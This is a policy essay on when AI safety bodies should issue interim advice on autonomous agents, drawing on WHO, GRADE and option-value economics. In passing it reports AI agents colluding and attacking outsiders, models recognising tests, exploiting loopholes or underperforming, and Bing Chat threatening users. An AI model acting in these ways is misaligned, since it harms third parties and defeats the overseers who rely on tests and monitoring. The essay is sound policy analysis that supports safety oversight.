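WHO had procedures for urgent guidelines before COVID-19. Norris (2018), in *Meeting public health needs in emergencies*, says a rapid advice guideline suits an established emergency in which countries need advice within several months. It takes two or three months and keeps most of the usual process, including a rapid review of benefits and harms, an expert meeting and approval by a central committee. According to the first part of *Development of rapid guidelines*, WHO may limit peer review to comments from three to six experts on the finished draft.

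When countries need advice within days or weeks and no guidance exists, WHO can issue a health emergency interim guideline instead. The guideline is based on existing reviews, evidence from similar problems and expert opinion, which must be identified as such. The central committee comments within 24 hours, but its approval is not required. WHO uses either procedure only if people can put the recommendations into practice quickly. It usually labels the resulting guidelines "interim" and requires a "review-by" date. A WHO slide presentation gives their shelf life as three to six months.

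The third part of *Development of rapid guidelines* includes a checklist on which guideline authors state why the routine process is unsuitable. Good reasons include a dangerous new situation and new safety evidence that would change a recommendation. WHO staff interviewed for the second part also mentioned pressure from member countries and the need to respond to public opinion. Those pressures might make an agency hurry, but they are not evidence that anyone needs the advice sooner.

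The NCSC's post would meet most of these conditions. The summer's incidents were new evidence about safety, and a deployer can change its agents' working hours in a day. The condition that no guidance exists is harder to meet, because the NCSC had co-authored guidance in May. The NCSC could reply that the May guidance did not take account of the incidents.

COVID-19 put WHO's methods under far greater strain. In March 2020, or February by another account, WHO formed a Rapid Review Group of experienced methodologists from several countries. They worked remotely on short-term contracts, often outside normal hours. Askie, Ballesteros Silva and colleagues, in *Evidence synthesis in pandemic times to inform global guidance*, report that the group worked 16,780 hours over 46 months, equivalent to little more than two full-time staff. They count 205 products, including 69 inventories of the available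 evidence, 44 rapid reviews and eight full systematic reviews, and mention 44 other projects that the group advised on or peer-reviewed. The products they itemise add up to 161, which is 44 short of the total, so the 205 probably include those projects. If so, the group spent an average of about 82 hours on each item.

The Independent Panel's *From Science to Policy* (2021), a background paper by the panel's secretariat, credits the group and a new publications committee with cutting the time needed to produce guidance from a few years to a few weeks. Its own examples are slower. Advice on corticosteroids appeared 72 days after WHO gained access to the trial data, and advice on remdesivir took 36 days under a faster process introduced in October 2020. For remdesivir, WHO could also use its own Solidarity trial of almost 12,000 patients.

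Askie and colleagues write that experimental studies could answer few of the questions the group received, and that the available research was often too broad for the decision at hand. Because requests were so numerous and urgent, the group could rarely follow even the normal steps of a rapid review. Its members debated which steps were indispensable and decided case by case. As Norris had pointed out in 2018, there was little research on which shortcuts were safest. Poor coordination wasted effort elsewhere. *The evolution and adaptation of evidence synthesis during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes Canadian teams that produced daily or weekly digests of new research for different clients, often unaware that others were doing the same.

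WHO's main difficulty with airborne spread was deciding what to accept as evidence, so a faster search alone could not have corrected its position.

### What counts as evidence about AI

A reviewer of advice on AI agents will find few controlled trials. The main sources are incident reports, capability tests, developers' disclosures and expert judgement.

Incident reports can prove that something is possible, but they seldom show how often it happens, because few give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, though AISI's report does. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing, so a company with good monitoring may look more dangerous than one with none. The organisation involved usually controls the logs, and first accounts can be incomplete. In August, *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating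 before they attacked Hugging Face in July, which emerged only after the first reports of the attack (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A report's findings about a model become less relevant with each new release, but those about slow alerts or absent staff may stay useful for years. Turner reports that the NCSC wants deployers to keep agents' transcripts and network logs, if possible in a form that nobody can alter. Future reviewers would benefit if deployers agreed to share them.

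Capability tests allow reviewers to count successes and failures under known conditions. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well when running overnight in a company's network. Independent testers also depend on developers for early access to new models. Test results go out of date quickly, too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

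Developers have the best access to their own models and decide most of what the public learns about them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks, but they are poor evidence of what it does. A company's admission that its model may be dangerous deserves more weight than a reassurance that it is safe. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though even such an admission can advertise how powerful a model is. Reviewers of drug trials can search public registers for studies whose results never appeared, but AI developers have no general duty to register a safety test before running it, so they can withhold an unfavourable result without anyone outside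 knowing the test took place. A disclosure may also apply to only one version of a model, and it becomes less useful when the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

Experts can give their judgement within days, and on some questions there is little other evidence. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, while outsiders often have to rely on what those companies publish. A safety body can reduce the resulting bias by collecting declarations of interest, as WHO does, and by asking each expert for a written estimate before any discussion. Judgements about what a model will do go out of date about as quickly as test results. Judgements about human behaviour, such as how well a tired employee responds to an alarm at night, stay useful for longer because that behaviour changes much more slowly.

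### The International AI Safety Report

Reviewers can start from existing syntheses of the research on AI risk. The fullest is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Outside specialists read early drafts, and reviewers from governments, universities, civil society and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI then commented on a complete one, though the writers had the final say. Their account of the process explains who wrote and checked the text but gives no search strategy or rules for excluding studies. Readers therefore cannot check for missed studies as easily as they could with a Cochrane review.

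The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. It summarizes what researchers know and where the gaps are, to help policymakers weigh the risk of acting too early against the risk of waiting too long. In October 2025 its chair, Yoshua Bengio, conceded that one edition a year was not enough, because significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. He was introducing the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which covered new capabilities. The Second Key Update followed in November. It covered safeguards and described their effectiveness as often uncertain. The 2026 edition came out after both updates, and apparently no further update had appeared by early December 2026, ten months later.

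Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes a second synthesis, a report of 1 July by a United Nations panel that covers seven areas ranging from AI science and security to human rights and child safety. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it might seem. Both appeared before the AISI incident in late July. Garritty and colleagues allow rapid reviewers to reuse sound existing reviews, and advise them to judge how current a review is by the date of its last search, which may be well before publication. For a question about agents, a reviewer could take the background from the February report and search mainly for newer evidence.

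### An illustration: ten days on the staffed-hours recommendation

Suppose that an AI safety body gives two reviewers, a search specialist and an engineer ten working days to review the staffed-hours recommendation. They might ask whether running newly deployed autonomous agents only in staffed hours, until their controls have proved effective, reduces harm compared with running them at all hours under the same controls. Without the words "under the same controls", the reviewers might credit the timetable with the benefits of better monitoring. They choose four outcomes: unsanctioned actions against outsiders, time from alert to shutdown, incidents discovered late and hours of useful work lost.

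| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Meet the issuer, two deployers and an open-source maintainer; publish a short protocol |
| 2–3 | Search for evidence; ask developers and deployers for logs |
| 4–5 | Screen the results, with a second person rereading every rejected incident report |
| 6–7 | Extract and check the data |
| 8 | Judge the risk of bias; collect written expert estimates |
| 9 | Draft the findings and send them to three outside reviewers |
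| 10 | Correct and publish, with a list of the shortcuts |

The timetable is tight but possible. According to *Informing evidence-based policy during the COVID-19 pandemic and recovery period*, the Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre took about a week to prepare an initial evidence summary during the pandemic, starting with a one-hour meeting to clarify the question.

The team would search one database of computing research and one of preprints, along with official guidance, incident reports and developers' safety documents. It would also ask the NCSC for the research behind its advice. A separate search would look for existing reviews of how people respond to alarms at night in hospitals and control rooms. The team would exclude studies of chatbots that cannot use tools, marketing material without data, and tests of models more than a year old. Research on night work would have no age limit.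 Language models could help with screening, which Garritty and colleagues permit under human supervision. Supervision would matter more than usual because the developer of the screening model might also be the subject of an incident report.

The team would probably find no direct comparison of staffed and unstaffed hours. It would have little evidence from small firms, few reports of near misses and no logs from companies that did not reply within the week. AISI's incident would be among the most detailed cases, though its evidence on staffed hours is mixed. Another year of searching journals would fill few of these gaps, because most of the missing evidence is in private logs or does not exist yet.

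On that evidence, the team could conclude that people can probably stop a misbehaving agent sooner if they are on shift and watching its activity live, and that staffed hours without live monitoring probably achieve little. It could not estimate how many incidents the restriction would prevent or how long a deployer should keep it. These findings would support the NCSC's mild suggestion for agents that people watch and can interrupt, but would give little support to restricting every new agent. As a simple next step, the team could ask a dozen willing deployers to run timed shutdown drills and report the results within two weeks.

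## When to issue advice before the evidence is in

A ten-day review would give an AI safety body only a partial answer, and the body would then have to choose between publishing advice based on it and waiting for better evidence. The usual argument for publishing right away is that organisations keep deploying AI while the body waits, decisive evidence will come too late to help them, and the body can easily withdraw advice that turns out to be wrong.

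Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only with a fourth, that the advice has a good enough chance of being right. Without that premise, the same argument would support arbitrary advice, such as running agents only on Tuesdays. How good the chance must be depends on the extent to which the first three premises are true.

### Testing the premises

Deployment generally continues. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. But releases of particular models sometimes stop or slow down. ICAEW reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became unavailable to the public days after its release in June 2026, following concerns about its ability to find and exploit software flaws, and that the White House then asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6. Such a pause gives a safety body more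 time, but only for the model concerned.

Companies can also hold back by themselves. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, a firm can deploy now at a cost it cannot recover, wait, or run a less expensive pilot to learn more before making the larger decision. If most firms with autonomous agents are still piloting them, there is less harm for early advice to prevent. Deployers would also have some guidance without the body's advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners had already advised in May that organisations introduce agents gradually, beginning with low-risk tasks, so further advice is useful only for what it adds to theirs.

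The second premise is one half of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks. The report traces the dilemma to two causes. Researchers cannot reliably explain what a model does or predict from pre-release tests how it will behave afterwards, and developers know things about their models that they do not publish. Time may help with the first cause, but it will not help with the second unless someone persuades or requires developers to share what they know.

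Even good evidence may not produce agreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that AI has no established process for forming a scientific consensus on policy, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, create one. The paper predates the United Nations' scientific panel, which may fill part of the gap. Until such a process works, a safety body that waits for consensus cannot predict how long it will wait.

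Some evidence can be gathered quickly. It may take years to learn how often agents misbehave at night, but timed shutdown drills could show within two weeks how long staff take to stop one. If the advice depends mainly on how quickly staff can stop an agent, the body issuing it should wait for the drill results.

The third premise is the weakest. The NCSC can take its post down faster than its readers can undo the decisions they based on it. Suppose a bank writes the staffed-hours recommendation into a contract with its software supplier, an insurer makes it a condition of cover, and a standards committee copies it into a draft. If the issuer withdraws the advice, it remains in all three texts until somebody revises them. Other firms may have hired night staff so that their agents could keep running. The OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs can be as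 irreversible as the harm it prevents, for example when the money is spent on equipment with only one use. A reversal may also reduce readers' trust in the issuer.

These costs fall mainly on the deployers who act first. Bengio and colleagues note that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk can lose ground to faster competitors, while the harms they prevent would often have fallen on other people. A careful firm that switches its agents off at six to protect strangers therefore bears costs that its less careful rival avoids. If the advice turns out to be wrong, everyone else learns this at the careful firm's expense, and that firm may be slower to follow the next piece of advice.

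### How much evidence to demand

Most of the public argument about acting early concerns binding rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can stop the evidence from appearing. Existing research is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. An unprecedented failure leaves no data until it happens. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the people who study AI, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries showed how effectively calls for more research can delay action.

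Casper and his co-authors therefore distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. Process regulation governs how they go about it, by requiring them to register models, report incidents or admit independent assessors. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, which produce the missing information and usually cost much less. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025 they credited the European Union with nine of them in full and the UK with one.

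Critics of early rules fear that governments will regulate the wrong thing or dangers that never arrive. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for the most powerful models and said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they know the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, because no past data exist to check the estimate against. Casper and colleagues quote all three positions and disagree with them.

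The critics can point to at least one early rule that has become outdated. Several governments use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models must meet their requirements. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers. Bengio and colleagues observe that this may make such thresholds less effective. Casper and his co-authors reply that governments had no better measure available, and that if the threshold only triggers a duty to register, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good defence of a registration rule, but it would not justify a ban based on the same threshold.

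The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for a high standard of evidence where policy is "highly committal". This principle implies that advice needs less evidence than a law, because nobody has to follow advice. Casper and his co-authors object that the essay's proposals are vague and that it did not list the industry ties of five of its authors, but neither objection counts against the principle. Both sides also favour measures that gather evidence, and the NCSC's advice to keep agents' transcripts and network logs is one such measure.

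This debate supports the staffed-hours recommendation less strongly. The recommendation limits what a deployer may do with an agent, so it resembles a substantive rule, and Casper and his co-authors accept that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules.

### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper and Claude Henry in another examined when it makes sense to take an irreversible step. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restated the argument as a choice over two periods.

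In an example with invented numbers, developing a piece of land would bring its owner 2 in the first period. In the second period, development is equally likely to be worth 10 more or 10 less than preserving the land, and the owner learns which at the start of that period. An owner who relies on averages expects to gain 2 now and nothing later, and so builds. An owner who waits can choose to build only if the news is good, which is worth 5 on average, compared with 2 for building immediately.

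If X is the later value of development compared with preservation, the value of keeping the option open is

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the owner expects from deciding after learning X, and the second is what the owner expects from deciding beforehand. The difference is 5 in the example and can never be negative, because an owner who learns X may always ignore it. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had simply used the averages.

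The argument for postponing a decision requires an irreversible step and some prospect of learning. Fisher stresses that postponing gains nothing without that prospect. The argument is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how much to do, as they usually can with AI, irreversibility does not always favour doing less.

People on either side of the AI debate can use this reasoning, because they can disagree about which step is irreversible. It mostly favours issuing the staffed-hours recommendation early. A deployer who has limited an agent to office hours can start running it at night once the evidence supports that, but nobody can be sure of removing malicious code after it has spread through other people's software. The case for early advice is weaker if the advice becomes part of contracts and standards, because it is then harder to reverse.

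*Pilot Early, Commit Late* warns, drawing on earlier research, that a decision made in stages is not automatically an option. The holder also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a real decision at the end. Interim guidance should meet the same conditions. The NCSC can withdraw its post, and deployers lose fairly little by following its suggestion about office hours, but the post has no review date, so nobody has committed to making the later decision.

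Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original paper assumed information would arrive whatever the owner did. With AI, much of it may come only from use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators learn about harms only from real adoption, the case for delay generally becomes a case for faster adoption, especially where adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. Gans's argument applies better to such gradual effects than to agents that attack outsiders. AISI learned a good deal about such agents from 122 runs, which would have been safer with the internet connection closed.

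Other economic models favour a middle course. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about risks over time, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. It concludes that a regulator who does not know which matters more gets the best worst-case result from an adjustable cap on how fast the technology grows.

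The staffed-hours recommendation is a crude speed limit of this sort. An agent limited to a 40-hour week runs 24% of the time, so its deployer keeps learning how it behaves, except at night.

### A break-even rule

These premises can be combined in one calculation. Suppose a piece of advice is right with probability p. If it is right, following it brings a benefit of B a month. If it is wrong, following it does harm of C a month, and reversing it causes a one-time loss of R, which covers rewritten contracts, retraining and any loss of trust in the issuer. After T months, the evidence shows whether the advice was right.

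A body that waits will learn the answer in month T and then do the right thing. Issuing now therefore makes a difference only to the first T months and to the cost of a reversal. If the advice is right, the body gains BT by issuing now. If it is wrong, the body loses CT + R. On average, issuing now is better if

pBT > (1 − p)(CT + R)

and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

(CT + R) / (BT + CT + R)

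B, C and R can be in any units, as long as all three use the same ones. The table uses invented values, with B at 10 and C at 4.

| Case | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in six months, reversal costs 30 | 60 | 54 | 0.47 |
| Answer in six months, reversal is free | 60 | 24 | 0.29 |
| Answer in two months, reversal costs 30 | 20 | 38 | 0.66 |

In the first case, the body should issue advice even when it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If reversal is free, only the monthly stakes matter, and the formula simplifies to C / (B + C). A three in ten chance of being right is then enough, which shows how much the usual argument depends on its third premise.

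In the third case, the second premise fails because the answer is only two months away. The gain from acting early falls by two-thirds, but the loss falls by less than a third, because reversing advice does the same harm however briefly the advice has stood. The body now needs to be about two-thirds sure before issuing advice.

By this rule, WHO could have recommended cloth masks on a fairly modest probability that they worked, since a mask costs little and people can easily stop wearing one. Recommending hydroxychloroquine required a much higher probability, because the drug carries heart risks and wider use threatened the supply for other patients.

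R is fixed in the rule, but advice that becomes entrenched gets harder to reverse each month. If R grows by 5 a month, a longer wait for evidence no longer lowers the break-even probability for issuing advice. In the example, that probability is 0.47 whether the answer takes six months or six years.

The rule also assumes that the answer arrives at the same time whether or not the body issues advice. But if every deployer followed advice to run new agents only during staffed hours, nobody could compare them with agents that ran all night. Suppose the answer would take six months without the advice and 18 months with it. The gain from correct advice would still be 60, because a body that waited would have issued it after six months anyway. But wrong advice would stay in force for 18 months and cost 102, including reversal, which raises the break-even probability from 0.47 to 0.63.

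Voluntary advice will seldom reach every deployer, so the body can usually still compare companies that follow it with companies that don't. That comparison is likely to be misleading, because companies that follow the advice probably also monitor their agents better. The body could preserve better evidence by asking a few deployers with good live monitoring to run sandboxed agents at night and share their logs.

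B is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because the restriction prevents nothing on most nights, and almost all of its value may come from preventing one rare, very expensive incident.

### When nobody can agree on p

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, which they made about catastrophes, also applies to this rule. Here too, there are no agreed data on whether staffed hours make agents safer, so two honest experts might put p at 0.3 and 0.6. With a break-even probability of 0.47, the first would wait and the second would issue the advice.

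The two experts may not have to settle their disagreement. Suppose the body drafts a milder version, which covers only agents that people are supposed to watch and suggests staffed hours as a first step. It would prevent less harm, perhaps 7 a month if right, but the losses would be only 1 a month if it is wrong and 5 if it has to be reversed. Over six months, waiting is best if p is below about 0.21, and the firm version is best if p is above about 0.70. The mild version is best for any p in between, which includes both experts' estimates, so both would choose it.

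If the experts refuse to give any probability, the body can compare regrets. The regret of a choice in a given scenario is the difference between its result and the result of the best choice in that scenario. The body works out each choice's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

| Choice | Regret if staffed hours help | Regret if they do not | Largest regret |
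|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Firm advice for all new agents | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Mild advice for watched agents | 18 | 11 | 18 |

The firm advice narrowly beats waiting, but the mild advice is much safer than either.

The scenarios should cover how the technology might develop as well as what might be true now. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) uses OECD scenarios that range from stalled to accelerating progress, without probabilities, and argues that public bodies need arrangements that would work in all of them. If progress slows, controls may catch up and make staffed hours unnecessary. If it continues at its current pace, people on shift may often stop an agent in time. If it accelerates, agents may do their damage before anyone can react. The first and last cases both belong in the table's "do not" column, so the ranking stays the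 same.

A weakness of this method is that anyone can make either waiting or issuing advice look unacceptable by adding a scenario in which it leads to disaster. A safety body should therefore admit a scenario only if someone can describe how it would come about and what evidence makes it plausible. It should also look for better options before comparing the ones it has. For example, if agents might soon act too fast for people to intervene, the table should also include advice on automatic shutdown.

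In practice, the comparison favours measures that are worth having in every scenario. Examples include Japan's advice on crowded and closed spaces and the NCSC's recommendations on logs, short-lived credentials and a reliable way to cut an agent off. A body could firmly recommend such measures at once and only suggest staffed hours, which is roughly what the NCSC did.

### What should prompt the first advice

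A body can decide in advance what will lead it to issue advice, so that it doesn't have to improvise. Bengio and colleagues describe the "if-then commitments" of several AI developers, which require specified safeguards once a model reaches a specified capability. Xavier recommends similar triggers to governments. People can agree in advance on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about when it will arrive.

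The simplest trigger is a scheduled review. Xavier wants public institutions to review their AI arrangements every three or six months, and a safety body could use the same dates to consider whether any new risk justifies advice. Fixed dates help the body resist pressure from ministers and the press, and notice slow changes that no single event would reveal. But if reviews are quarterly, a risk that emerges at a random moment will go unreviewed for about six weeks on average.

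Incidents determined when the NCSC published its post, 23 days after AISI stopped its runs. The NCSC could move that fast because, as CIR Magazine reports, it had already been researching agents for some time. An incident gives readers a reason to pay attention and the issuer a concrete failure to address, but waiting for one means the advice comes after harm or a narrow escape. Somebody must also notice and disclose the incident, and the cases that become public may be more dramatic than typical ones.

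Capability triggers can work before anyone has been hurt. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), published on 18 June, responded to advanced models that had been shown to find flaws in software. It told network defenders that effective security controls were still the best defence, which would have been sound advice even if the danger had been exaggerated. However, somebody must measure the capability, and models that recognise a test may underperform. The body issuing the advice must also choose a measure that stays relevant, as the experience with training thresholds shows. For the staffed-hours recommendation, a sensible trigger might be when widely used agents can work unattended for longer than an office day, because their runs will then continue into the night unless someone stops them.

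A safety body should rely on capability triggers where it can, since incidents and scheduled reviews often come too late. It still needs incident triggers for what capability tests miss, and regular review dates for anything that neither has caught.

### Anthropic's provisional safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, without knowing whether the model had reached the capability threshold for them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires these protections when a model reaches a set threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also when the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic called the decision a "precautionary and provisional action".

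Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the higher standard, but that the company had begun work on it because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. The protections included classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material on these weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing costs and acknowledged that the classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions. It also saw a benefit in testing and improving the protections before it needed them.

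This looks like a good decision under the break-even rule. The possible harm was extreme, the restriction covered a narrow range of subjects, and Anthropic could remove the classifiers if they proved unnecessary. Many of the security controls would have been worth keeping anyway. Anthropic also bore most of the burden itself, whereas a safety body's advice burdens other organisations and so needs a better justification.

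A rule that applies whenever nobody can rule out a danger could apply to everything. Anthropic's version had limits in practice, because the company ruled out the need for Level 3 protections for Sonnet 3.7, and for anything stronger than Level 3 for Opus 4. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for checking such decisions before a release. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One commenter there could not see how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached Level 3 from one it was only treating as if it had.

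Other developers also added precautionary safeguards in 2025, some of them after new models had set off early warnings, as Bengio and colleagues record.

Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. The company apparently never announced whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, came out under the same standard, and the provisional safeguards became the usual ones.

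## How to label provisional advice

Anthropic called its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 provisional but set no date for deciding whether to keep them. A reader could have taken the word to mean that the evidence was weak, that the company was only lightly committed to the safeguards, or that it would soon drop them. "Interim" is just as vague when a public body uses it, because it does not distinguish between the certainty of the evidence, the strength of the recommendation, how long the issuer expects the advice to last, and whether anyone has to comply.

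The strength of the evidence, the firmness of the advice, its expected duration and its legal force can occur in almost any combination. When the CDC and FDA recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, they had only six reports of clots, but their advice was firm and they expected it to last for days. The FDA's authorisation of hydroxychloroquine had legal force but rested on weak evidence, and it permitted the drug's use without recommending it.

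Readers who confuse the four can make serious mistakes. A deployer may ignore urgent advice because it takes "interim" to mean "optional", or write a tentative suggestion into its contracts because it takes "official" to mean "compulsory". A deployer that expects a replacement soon may wait for it, which in the NCSC's case would have meant at least fifteen weeks without the recommended controls. The NCSC was reasonably clear about binding force. DIGIT reports that the NCSC meant its recommendations to help organisations make informed decisions about deploying agents. It was much less clear about the advice's certainty and lifespan.

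### GRADE

Health agencies already use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. More than 100 organisations endorse it, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* It doesn't rate how long advice should last or how binding it is, so an issuer has to add those ratings.

A GRADE panel first defines the question, the alternatives and the outcomes that matter most to the people facing the decision. For each outcome, it takes the best available estimate of the effect, preferably from a systematic review, and rates its certainty in that estimate. The overall certainty rating is usually the lowest rating given to any outcome critical to the decision.

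| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The panel is very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from other studies at low. The panel can then take off one or two levels for each of five problems:

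- risk of bias in the studies
- imprecision, when the right decision would differ between the two ends of the confidence interval
- inconsistency, when the studies disagree
- indirectness, when the people, the measure or the outcome studied differ from those in the question
- publication bias, when unfavourable results have probably stayed unpublished

*Core GRADE 4* (2025) advises suspecting publication bias when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry. The same warning applies to developers' tests of their own models. A panel can occasionally raise the rating if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose produces a bigger effect, or if any remaining bias would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

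The evidence for the staffed-hours recommendation would rate poorly on this scale. AISI's exercise was not a trial of staffed hours, so it starts at low certainty. It is also indirect, because a bank would not normally switch off the misuse filters. A panel would probably rate the evidence on harm to outsiders as very low certainty. Timed shutdown drills could provide stronger evidence. If a deployer randomly assigned drills to noon or midnight, the results would start at high certainty for the time it takes to stop an agent. They would drop a level or two as evidence about harm, because shutdown time is only a proxy for the harm that a quick shutdown may prevent.

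GRADE's definitions also require an estimated effect, and nobody has estimated how many incidents the staffed-hours restriction prevents. An AI safety body could instead rate how certain it is that the restriction reduces harm at all.

These ratings require judgment, and BMJ Best Practice accepts that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. If the panel publishes its reasons, readers can see where the disagreement lies. HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a health information network's digest of the latest GRADE papers, says a panel's tables should include the reasons for each rating and a plain-language summary.

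A panel decides the strength of a recommendation separately. It makes a strong recommendation if it thinks all or almost all informed people would choose the action, and a conditional (or weak) one if it thinks most would but a substantial number would not. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* uses the standard wording, "we recommend" for strong advice and "we suggest" for conditional advice, and says policymakers can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations.

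The strength of a recommendation depends on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what people value, and practical matters such as cost and feasibility. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty and calls for conditional ones when certainty is low, except in special circumstances. Better evidence would not necessarily make the staffed-hours recommendation strong, because a bank with a night shift and a five-person firm could agree about the evidence and still sensibly choose differently.

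### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Panels often break the rule against basing strong recommendations on weak evidence. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (Alexander et al., 2014) examined 116 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found 43 that graded both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendations. Those 43 guidelines made 456 recommendations, 289 of them strong. Of the strong recommendations, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

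Two years later, Alexander, Brito and colleagues sorted the 160 by type in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*. They judged that 25 belonged to special situations in which GRADE accepts strong advice on weak evidence. In another 33, the WHO panel had underrated its evidence, which deserved moderate or high certainty. A further 29 were statements of good practice that did not need grading, and the remaining 73 should have been conditional. By this count, WHO overstated about a quarter of all its strong recommendations, a poor record but much better than 55% suggests.

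*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in eight Irish national guidelines. Of 151 strong recommendations, 96 were based on low or very low certainty evidence, or had no studies behind them. Most of the 96 that had some evidence fitted one of GRADE's special situations, though none of the guidelines mentioned this. The Irish panels may look better than WHO's because half of their guidelines dealt with emergencies, or because Chong and colleagues judged more leniently.

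They also list reasons why panels prefer strong wording, including a fear that readers will ignore conditional advice, the needs of health ministries, and experts' own confidence in a treatment. The fear has some basis, since countries have adopted WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. But strong recommendations often have larger benefits or better evidence, so the wording may explain only part of the difference. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* adds another reason, which is that a measure has been used for a long time without any sign of harm. An AI safety body can seldom make that argument about agents, because few deployers have used them for long.

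MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes all five of GRADE's special situations as cases in which a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved its advice wrong.

| Situation | Medical example |
|---|---|
| A threat to life, and a measure that may help at tolerable cost | For the antiviral oseltamivir in avian influenza |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Against azathioprine with prednisone for a scarring lung disease |
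| Benefits possibly equal, one option clearly safer or cheaper | For treating a stomach infection before trying radiotherapy in an early lymphoma |
| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly riskier | Against some newer blood thinners in pregnancy |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Against testosterone supplements, which may spread prostate cancer |

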